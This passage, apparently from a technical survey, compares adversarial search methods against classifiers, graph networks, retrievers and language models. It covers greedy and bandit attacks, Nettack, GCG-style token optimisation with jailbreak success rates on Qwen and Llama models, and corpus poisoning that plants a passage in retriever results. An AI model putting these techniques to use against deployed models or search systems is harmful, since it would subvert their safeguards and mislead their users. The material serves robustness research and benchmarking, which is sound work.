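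The learned attack is also less effective. With two words replaced, Greedy Attack reduced the film-review classifier's accuracy by 75% and Gumbel Attack by 25%. However, Gumbel Attack's altered reviews worked about as well on networks with a different structure, while Greedy Attack's lost some of their effect. Perhaps an exact search finds flips that exploit peculiarities of one model.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

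Greedy search can miss the best set of flips, but the submodularity condition that Lei and colleagues use limits the loss. Let f(S) be the highest score for the attacker's target class that is reachable by changing only positions in the set S. A larger set never lowers f, because the attacker can leave any word as it is. The function is submodular if, for any sets X ⊆ Y and any position i outside Y,

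f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

In other words, a position adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it.

The 1 − 1/e bound follows from this in a few lines. Let R be the gap between the current score and the best score possible with k positions. Adding all k of the best positions would close the gap, and by submodularity their separate gains add up to at least R. At least one of them must therefore gain R/k or more, and greedy search picks a position that gains at least as much. Each step thus leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most

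(1 − 1/k)ᵏ < 1/e ≈ 0.37

Greedy search therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. The guarantee is higher for small budgets, at 75% for two positions and 67% for five.

Of the two kinds of text classifier for which Lei and colleagues prove submodularity, the first is a convolutional network, which applies learned filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. The proof requires that:

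- the network has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no softmax;
- the windows don't overlap;
- the weights that combine the filters' responses are never negative;
- no allowed replacement lowers any filter's response.

Keeping only the highest response creates diminishing returns. If changing either of two windows would raise a filter's highest response from 0 to 1, changing both would still raise it only to 1.

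The second kind is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. The weights from one memory state to the next and from memory to output must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases. The slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all increase somewhere, so these functions qualify only if their inputs stay within a range where the slope doesn't increase.

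The classifiers that Lei and colleagues attacked don't meet these conditions. Their convolutional network kept dropout on, and their recurrent network had 512 memory units. In *AdvCat*, Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection to earlier guarantees for greedy search on categorical data, which required all of a classifier's parameters to be non-negative.

Even where the guarantee holds, the attack may fail. Suppose the target class needs a score above 0, the input starts at −3, and the best five replacements would raise it to +1. Greedy search with five positions is certain to gain at least 67% of those 4 points, which could still leave the score at about −0.3. The value of f(S) can also be hard to compute, because it is a maximum over all combinations of replacements at the positions in S. With 15 replacements per position, five positions have about a million combinations.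 In the one-number recurrent network, the best word at each position doesn't depend on the other words, so the attacker can choose each one separately. In other models, a search that keeps its earlier replacements fixed may not find the true value of f(S).

Lei and colleagues' attack directly tests combinations of allowed replacements for the five words whose embeddings have the largest gradients, then applies the best combination. On Yelp reviews, with up to 20% of the words replaced, it succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with 45.0% for greedy search one word at a time and 9.1% for a pure gradient method. Dropout probably explains part of its advantage over greedy search. With dropout on, two runs on the same text give different scores, and this noise can hide the small effect of replacing one word, while the larger effect of replacing five is easier to detect.

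### FEAT, a bandit search for categorical data

Greedy search can need many more model runs on categorical data. Forward stepwise greedy search tests each new feature together with every subset of the features it has already changed, so it can reconsider earlier changes, but the number of subsets doubles every round. For the intrusion-detection records used to test PCAA, which have 20 features with 1,103 possible values each, five rounds would take up to 576,000 runs.

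*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposes FEAT, which avoids testing all these subsets. FEAT ranks features by the size of their gradients, changes some of them, and ranks again. This approach draws on orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a solution by repeatedly adding the component most strongly related to what remains unexplained.

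Between rankings, FEAT treats the choice of feature as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide the available plays between those that have paid well and those barely tried. In FEAT, each feature corresponds to a machine, and each play changes the feature and runs the model. The reward is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, plus 1 to keep it from being negative.

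Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and keep the L features with the largest gradients.
2. Try changing each of them once and record the reward.
3. Change the feature with the highest value of the formula below, update its record, and repeat a set number of times.
4. Return to step 1 with the altered input.

For a feature tried t_l times out of t tries in total, the formula is

average reward + √(α · variance · ln t / t_l) + (ln t) / t_l

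where the variance is that of the feature's rewards and α controls how much the search explores. Suppose that, after ten tries, feature A has an average reward of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01 over five tries, while feature B has earned 0.6 in its only try. With α = 3, A scores 1.48 and B scores 2.90. The attacker tries B next, because a single result gives little information about it.

The table compares FEAT with forward stepwise greedy search, which had up to 1,000 seconds per input.

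| Data and budget | Greedy: success | Greedy: time | FEAT: success | FEAT: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 6 flips | 97% | 0.52 s | 97% | 0.14 s |
| Intrusion detection, 5 flips | 80% | 136 s | 92% | 0.28 s |
| Malware, 14 flips | 88% | 435 s | 91% | 2.89 s |
| Health records, 6 flips | 84% | 482 s | 94% | 0.35 s |

FEAT succeeded at least as often as greedy search on all four datasets and was up to about 1,400 times faster, though some of greedy search's failures may be attacks that ran out of time. The reported query counts are harder to interpret, because FEAT averaged 111 model queries on the intrusion records, while testing every value of even one feature would take 1,102. The software may also select values by gradient, or it may count queries differently from the paper's formula.

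Both parts of the method matter on the intrusion records. A bandit search over randomly drawn features succeeded on 74% of inputs, and a greedy search within a gradient shortlist succeeded on 77%. A method that selected features by gradient but didn't test them together with earlier changes succeeded on only 59%.

Bao and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best feature on the shortlist. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of tries. But it doesn't cover features that the gradient left off the shortlist, and it assumes that each feature's reward distribution stays the same, although every flip changes the input. They acknowledge that they lack a proof for changing rewards and rely instead on experiments in which the rewards stayed fairly stable between rankings.

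### Exact scores on a simplified graph model

Zügner and colleagues reduce the cost of each exact evaluation by simplifying the model. Their attack, Nettack, removes the ReLU from a two-layer graph convolutional network, which leaves a surrogate with the class scores

Â²XW

Here X is the table of node properties and W is a single table of learned weights. Â is the adjacency matrix with each node linked to itself and each edge scaled down according to how many edges its two nodes have.

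Only the target node's row of Â² affects its prediction, and the row's entries are 0 for all nodes more than two steps away. Adding or removing an edge changes the edge counts of its two nodes and the two-step paths through them. Zügner and colleagues' formula for edge flips updates each entry of the row for these changes in constant time, so the attacker doesn't have to multiply the matrices again. An attacker who may change only the target's edges has 2,809 possible edge flips on Cora-ML and can compute the exact score of each.

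In every round, Nettack compares the best edge flip with the best property flip and makes the better one, until the budget runs out. To keep the altered graph inconspicuous, it considers only edge flips that don't noticeably change the distribution of edges per node, and it adds only words that tend to occur with words the node already has. Afterwards, the researchers train an ordinary graph convolutional network on the altered graph.

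The table gives the share of target nodes that this network still classified correctly. The random method adds edges between the target and nodes of other classes.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| One-step sign attack | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |

On the two citation networks, the one-step attack already fooled the model on nearly every target, so exact scores could add little. Wu and colleagues later found no difference between the two attacks on either network, using 40 targets each. But on PolBlogs, the one-step attack did worse than the random method, while the model classified only 6% of targets correctly after Nettack. Nodes in PolBlogs have 27 edges on average, and those in Cora-ML have about six. Since the budget is the target's number of edges plus two, the attacks make many more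 flips on PolBlogs, so errors in the estimate may matter more there.

Zügner and colleagues also plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss for edge flips, and the two often differed, sometimes in sign. Nettack avoids this error, but its scores are exact only for the surrogate model. The real network has a ReLU and learns new weights from the altered graph, so the attack still depends on the two models responding similarly to the same edits. Nettack remains a standard baseline, for example in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

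### Checking a gradient shortlist

Language models are too large to simplify in this way, and their vocabularies are too large for full greedy search. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the one-step estimate to select candidates and exact losses to choose among them. As an optimisation method, it repeats four steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get a gradient entry for every token at every position.
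2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative entries, which the estimate predicts will lower the loss most.
3. Draw B candidates, each of which replaces one token with a random token from the shortlist for its position.
4. Run the model on all B candidates and continue from the one with the lowest loss.

In the version that Cardoso and colleagues describe, each iteration draws a single position and takes all the candidates from it.

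A noisy ranking is good enough because step 4 checks exact losses. Suppose the best flip on a shortlist ranks only 40th by gradient. An attacker who simply made the top-ranked flip would miss it, but checking exact losses finds it if it is among the candidates drawn. A badly overrated flip only wastes one model run. Errors also don't build up across iterations, because the attacker measures the loss of the chosen input each time. In HotFlip's beam search, they can. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* depends on this tolerance, since its predicted gradients only have to put enough good tokens on the shortlist.

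Simple probability shows how much the checking achieves by itself. If the attacker draws B flips at random from all possible ones, the chance that at least one belongs to the best 1% is

1 − 0.99ᴮ

If a gradient shortlist is only moderately informative, so that 5% of its flips belong to this group, the chance becomes 1 − 0.95ᴮ.

| Candidates tested | Random draw | Draw from the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
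| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 150 | 77.9% | 99.95% |
| 500 | 99.3% | nearly 100% |

For a 90% chance of testing at least one of the best 1% of flips, the attacker needs 230 random candidates but only 45 from the shortlist, even though 95% of the shortlisted flips are outside the best 1%. The shortlist therefore saves 185 forward passes, and the gradient pass that produces it takes about as long as three.

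Late in a search, however, most of the best 1% of flips (9,750 of 975,000) may no longer lower the loss. If only one flip in 10,000 still helps, 150 random candidates include a helpful one 1.5% of the time. The gradient then matters much more, provided it still ranks the remaining good flips highly.

### Five tokens at each of 30 positions

The search's success also depends on how the attacker spreads the candidates over the text. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* starts from a version of HotFlip that picks one position at random, takes the 150 tokens with the best estimates there, and checks their exact losses. If no replacement at that position improves the loss, all 150 evaluations are wasted, and the attacker may pick the same position again later.

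The paper's alternative, AGGD, takes the five highest-ranked tokens at each of the 30 positions. This also gives 150 candidates, but with high-ranked tokens from every position instead of low-ranked tokens from one. If none of them lowers the loss, the attacker tries the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at each position, and so on down the ranking. With a vocabulary of 32,500, an attacker who found no improvement would test every possible single flip in 6,500 rounds.

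The experiments planted one passage among 10,000, and an attack on a question succeeded if the retriever returned that passage in its top 20 results. The test questions came from the Natural Questions (NQ) and MS MARCO collections, and the attacker had not used them to build the passage. All three methods in the table check 150 candidates per step for 2,000 steps. ANCE and Contriever are two of the five retrievers tested.

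| Candidates | ANCE, NQ | ANCE, MS MARCO | Contriever, NQ | Contriever, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 31.00% | 49.42% | 80.24% | 66.86% |
| HotFlip | 65.68% | 76.16% | 91.08% | 83.72% |
| AGGD | 80.92% | 93.60% | 92.50% | 85.47% |

Against ANCE, AGGD beat HotFlip by 15.24 percentage points on NQ and 17.44 on MS MARCO. The paper's introduction gives AGGD's two scores as 80.92% and 65.68%, but its results table shows that 65.68% is HotFlip's score on NQ.

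The gain was much smaller on the other retrievers. On Contriever, AGGD was less than two points better, and random candidates with exact checks already succeeded on 80% of the NQ questions. On two versions of the DPR retriever, no method exceeded 13%, and HotFlip was slightly ahead in one of the four comparisons.

The paper also compared the candidate sets directly, using Contriever and 400 random passages. AGGD's set contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time and HotFlip's less than 13%. These shares add up to almost 100%, so "best" probably means the best among the candidates the methods proposed, not among all possible flips. This would also fit the paper's finding that the truly best token was in the gradient's top ten only 58% of the time. The comparison supports spreading candidates over all positions, but it does not show how often both methods miss a better flip.

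## What direct comparisons of attacks show

Most papers that propose an attack compare it with older ones, but the attacks often differ in more than the search method. The new attack may set looser limits on replacements, run the model more often or have better-tuned settings. To find out what a search method or a gradient contributes, a study has to keep the other conditions the same.

### How much the rules matter

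Yoo and colleagues compared search methods while keeping the allowed word changes fixed. They attacked two text classifiers, BERT and an LSTM, under three sets of rules. The first set allows only replacements that are close to the original word in an embedding space, the second takes replacements from the word database WordNet, and the third takes them from another, HowNet. All three require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and the altered text to score as very similar to the original on an automatic measure.

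The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews. Particle swarm search keeps a population of texts and moves each one toward the best versions found so far.

| Search | Embedding neighbors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% |
| Beam of 8 | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% |
| Words ranked by hiding each one | 33.2% | 55.3% | 92.3% |
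| Words ranked by gradient | 33.2% | 53.7% | 77.6% |
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% |

The best search beats the worst by 17 to 24 percentage points when the rules are the same (within a column). The success rate is 42 to 59 points higher under the HowNet rules than under the embedding rules when the search is the same (within a row). Even taking the words in random order works better under the HowNet rules (72.3%) than particle swarm search does under the embedding rules (47.2%).

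Published comparisons have confused the effect of an attack's search method with the effect of its rules on allowed changes. TextFooler, an attack that ranks words by importance, had a higher reported success rate than Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) traced the difference to TextFooler's more lenient enforcement of its rules. With the same search but stricter rules, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

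Lenient rules also let through texts whose meaning has changed. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults correctly labelled the sentiment of 88.8% of the original texts but only 71.9% of the adversarial ones. In some reported successes, then, the model was probably right to change its answer. Readers did significantly worse on the texts from five of the nine attacks, but still labelled over 80% of the texts from the other four correctly.

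Very strict rules have the opposite drawback: they leave the search very few replacements to choose from. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tested the embedding rules in *Don't Search for a Search Method* and found that the average word had only 0.72 permitted replacements. Under these rules, greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of film reviews, and a random search, which kept any replacement that helped, succeeded on 17.3%. Without the rules, the success rates were 100% and 98.7%.

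Berger and colleagues conclude that the tasks are too easy and the rules too strict to tell search methods apart. This is true of the success rates, but the searches differed in how many words they changed. Without the rules, random search altered 37.5% of the words and greedy search 9.2%, so an attacker who can change only a few words would still want greedy search. Greedy search needed about 1,110 queries per text, compared with 16 for random search.

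### Query limits and the order of words

The most successful search method can also depend on the query limit. On Yelp reviews and film reviews, Yoo and colleagues found that ranking the words first gave the highest success rates when the attacker could run the model only a few times. At higher limits, greedy and beam search had higher success rates. Particle swarm search had the highest success rate in the table, 1.2 percentage points above beam search, but used about six times as many queries on average.

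In one version of the ranked search in their experiment, the attacker uses the size of the gradient only to decide which word to change first, and still chooses the replacement using exact model runs. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and rules, the gradient order beat a random one 12 times, tied once and lost twice. The average gain was only 1.4 points, partly because the gradient order lost by 14 points in one case.

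Ranking words by hiding each one in turn and measuring the effect worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient in 12 of the 15 cases, but the gradient ranking was faster. On Yelp reviews under the embedding rules, attacks using either ranking succeeded 33.2% of the time, but those using the gradient needed 55 queries per successful attack, compared with 187 for those that hid each word.

### Recovering prompts from images

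*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* compares methods that use the gradient more fully. Its authors took 100 prompts written for an image generator, made ten images from each, and used every method to recover a prompt from each image. The optimisers maximised CLIP similarity, as in Wen and colleagues' test of PEZ. The authors then compared images generated from the recovered prompts with the original images.

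PEZ, GCG and a random search each ran for 3,000 steps. The random search worked like GCG without the gradient, testing random single-token replacements and keeping the best. Its new images matched the originals about as closely as GCG's did, and its recovered prompts were about as close to the real ones. Both methods came close to their best prompt within about 25 steps and then improved very slowly.

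The paper does not establish why the gradient made so little difference. Both methods tested 512 replacements per step, which probably explains part of it, because that was enough for random draws to include some of the best replacements early in the search. This can't explain the later steps, when few helpful replacements remain. Perhaps the gradient no longer ranked those well, or no single replacement could improve the prompt much.

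PEZ improved more slowly but steadily, and its prompts eventually produced images closer to the originals than GCG's did. It also needed far less computation, because a PEZ step takes one gradient pass, while a GCG step takes a gradient pass and 512 model runs. If a gradient pass takes as long as three model runs, GCG used roughly 170 times as much computation in the same number of steps.

The methods ranked differently on CLIP similarity, the score they were maximising. GCG and AutoDAN, an optimiser that also favours fluent text, scored highest, with PEZ a close third. All the optimisers scored higher than the original prompts, even though those prompts had produced the images.

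Captions from an ordinary captioning model had lower CLIP scores than prompts from any of the optimisers, but they produced images closer to the originals. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, where lower is better, images from the captions scored 270, images from PEZ's prompts scored 280, and new images from the original prompts scored 210. GCG had a higher CLIP score than PEZ, but PEZ's images were closer to the originals. Past a certain point, raising the CLIP score evidently did not improve the images.

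### Fourteen optimisers with the same compute budget

Ben-Tov and Sharif made the broadest comparison, testing 14 optimisers on four open language models of 8 to 26 billion parameters. In each run, the optimiser searched for a string of 20 tokens that minimised the model's loss on a fixed output. Each optimiser attempted 15 tasks on each model, with three random starts per task, for a total of 180 runs.

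Every run stopped after at most 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly what an ordinary GCG run takes. This is fairer than giving each run the same number of steps or the same amount of time. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their version of GCG with a popular existing one at identical settings, the two reached nearly the same average loss (0.60 and 0.63), but one took about 60 minutes and the other 149, purely because of differences in the code.

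For each run, they ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks. The table shows five of the optimisers. PAL and MAC are variants of GCG. MAC adds momentum, as AtkSE does for graphs, and PAL changes how the attack samples candidates. RAL is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, so it draws candidates at random.

| Optimiser | Uses the gradient | Checks candidates by exact loss | Mean rank |
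|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Yes | Yes | about 3 |
| MAC | Yes | Yes | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Yes | Yes | about 4.5 |
| RAL | No | Yes | about 5 |
| HotFlip | Yes | No | last |

HotFlip, which skips the exact checks, did significantly worse than every other optimiser, including those that use no gradient. A HotFlip step takes very little computation, so the limit allowed it many more steps than the others, but this didn't make up for the errors in its choices. The version tested follows a single sequence of flips, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues' strongest attack used beam search and might have done better.

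GBDA and PEZ, the two continuous relaxations, also did worse than most of the other attacks. PEZ had done better with image prompts, where it beat GCG on the final images. The earlier comparison already noted that GCG worked on language models and PEZ did not, and suggested that the models or the shapes of their losses might differ. The measure of success also differs, since even with image prompts PEZ was slightly behind GCG on the CLIP score itself.

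Two beam searches that build the string one token at a time also ranked low, but they stop once the string is complete, sometimes after using less than a tenth of the compute budget. They ranked higher when Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the ranking with smaller budgets. The overall order barely changed at a third of the full budget (a correlation of 0.98 with the full-budget ranking) or a tenth (0.91). At a thirtieth, the correlation fell to 0.58, although PAL still ranked first and HotFlip last.

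### What the gradient adds

In the statistical test that Ben-Tov and Sharif used, with 14 optimisers and 180 runs, a difference in mean rank is significant if it exceeds 1.48. PAL ranked above GCG by slightly more than that and above RAL by about two places, so both differences are significant. GCG ranked above RAL, but that difference is not significant, and neither is the difference between PAL and MAC.

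The comparison of PAL and RAL comes closest to isolating the effect of the gradient, and it suggests that the gradient helps. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because PAL tests 128 candidates per step and RAL tests only 32, so RAL takes about four times as many steps with the same computation. Small batches might help or hurt a random search, and finding out would require a test with equal batch sizes.

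RAL's near-tie with GCG does not show that the gradient is useless, because GCG tests 16 times as many candidates per step and so takes far fewer steps. PAL uses the same kind of gradient as GCG with a quarter of the candidates, and it ranked about 1.5 places ahead of GCG. The search settings thus made nearly as much difference as the gradient. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent designed optimisers, mostly by recombining and tuning known ones, that reached lower losses at the same compute budget. The paper also warns that comparisons with untuned baselines can exaggerate a new method's advantage.

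The threshold of 1.48 may also be too low. The test treats the 180 runs as independent, but they include three attempts at each task on each model. If those attempts tend to produce the same ranking, there is less evidence than the test assumes. With 60 independent comparisons, the same formula gives a threshold of 2.56, which is more than PAL's lead over RAL. Averaging the three attempts before ranking would remove some noise and could widen the gaps, so the lead might still exceed the threshold.

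Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar order in a second experiment, which ran the same 14 optimisers on four text retrievers. Here a 30-token string had to make a passage match chosen questions. The mean ranks had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the language models, and PAL (2.31), MAC (2.48) and GCG (3.14) again had the best mean ranks. With 96 runs instead of 180, the threshold for separating two optimisers rises to 2.03, so the differences between these three are too small to rank them.

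They also combined MAC's momentum with PAL's candidate sampling. The combination had the best mean rank in both experiments, but its lead was not significant in either. On the language models its mean rank was 3.26, against 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC. The mean ranks for PAL and MAC are slightly higher than in the table because this ranking includes a fifteenth optimiser.

Loss predicted the outcome better here than in the image study. The ranking of optimisers by loss correlated at 0.90 with their ranking by the language models' actual outputs. For the retrievers, the correlation with how often the passage appeared in the top ten search results was about 0.95. These figures are averages over many runs, so a string with a low loss can still fail. Ranks also omit the size of the differences, and an optimiser can win most runs by a tiny margin.

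### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

If exact checks correct for a poor shortlist, GCG should work nearly as well with an approximate gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* provides evidence for this. Its attack predicts the gradient by multiplying the activations of an intermediate layer of the language model by a fixed matrix. The researchers fit this matrix in advance to true gradients from earlier attack runs.

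They tried the predicted gradient in GCG, which checks its candidates, and in the one-step sign attack, which doesn't. This version of the sign attack changes the embeddings directly, so its result may not correspond to any text. The table gives success rates on one benchmark.

| Model | GCG, true gradient | GCG, predicted | One-step, true gradient | One-step, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
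| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 24.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 18.6% | 15.4% |

For GCG, the differences are within the margin of error. The one-step attack's success rate fell by about half on two of the three models. On a second benchmark, the one-step attack's success rate against Qwen2.5-3B fell from 22% to 4%, while GCG again did no worse with the predicted gradient. The comparison isn't exact because the two attacks use separately fitted predictors, but we would expect this pattern if the exact checks catch most of the prediction errors.

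The ranking changes if the measure is successful attacks per second. With the predicted gradient, the one-step attack had five to six times as many successes per second, even though each attempt was less likely to succeed. GCG had 2 to 2.4 times as many wherever it succeeded at all. Its gain is smaller because it still has to run the model on every candidate.

These figures exclude the time to fit the predictor. For a related one-step attack on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took 159 to 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked inputs. A new model or a different kind of input may require a new predictor.

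The experiment doesn't show how much of GCG's success is due to the predicted gradient. The paper's random baseline draws one random string per task and never improves it, so it lacks both the gradient and the exact checks. Its low success rates, such as 5.9% against Qwen2.5-3B, show only that searching helps. A fairer baseline would draw candidates at random and then check them, as RAL does, and RAL's result suggests that this could come close to GCG.

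### GCG, beam search and a hybrid

Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods of activating 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The gradient-free method is a beam search that adds one token at a time, choosing from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. Their own hybrid method, ADAPT, starts with several beam searches and then improves the results with both gradient-guided swaps and swaps generated by the language model. Another method, EPO, is a version of GCG that also optimizes for fluency.

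| Comparison | Share of features on which the first method won |
|---|---|
| GCG against beam search | 56.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| ADAPT against beam search | 84.0% |

GCG's overall lead over beam search is small but unlikely to be due to chance. If the methods were equally good and the features independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. GCG was clearly better in the early layers, but beam search was slightly better in the last ones, so a study of a single layer could have favored either method.

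The beam search did much better here than the similar methods did in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, probably in part because the runs were short. Cardoso and colleagues' runs took about 80 seconds each, and beam search also ranked higher at small compute budgets in the larger test. The difference in tasks may also matter, since some features respond mainly to a single word, which a search through likely tokens may find quickly.

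This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. GCG can replace a token anywhere in the text, while the beam search only adds tokens at the end. This restriction is a handicap here because the researchers measured the activation at the last token, so each addition moves the point of measurement. If the feature responds to one particular word, the search may repeat that word instead of improving the text before it. The researchers also used GCG to improve six texts separately and reported the best, which gave it an advantage over EPO, whose texts tend to become variations of one another.

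ADAPT's success also has several possible causes, because it changes the starting text, the number of texts and the kinds of swaps all at once. In a separate test on 50 features, most of them difficult, GCG did better in 62% of cases when it started from text written by a language model than when it started from random tokens. At least some of ADAPT's advantage therefore probably comes from its beam-search start. GCG and beam search also tended to fail on different features, so a hybrid could improve on both.

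A strong activation is useful to these researchers only if they can tell from the text what the feature responds to. Three people, one of them an author, rated texts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern). For GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.65, so activation was a fair but imperfect guide to how clear the pattern was. ADAPT's texts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's.
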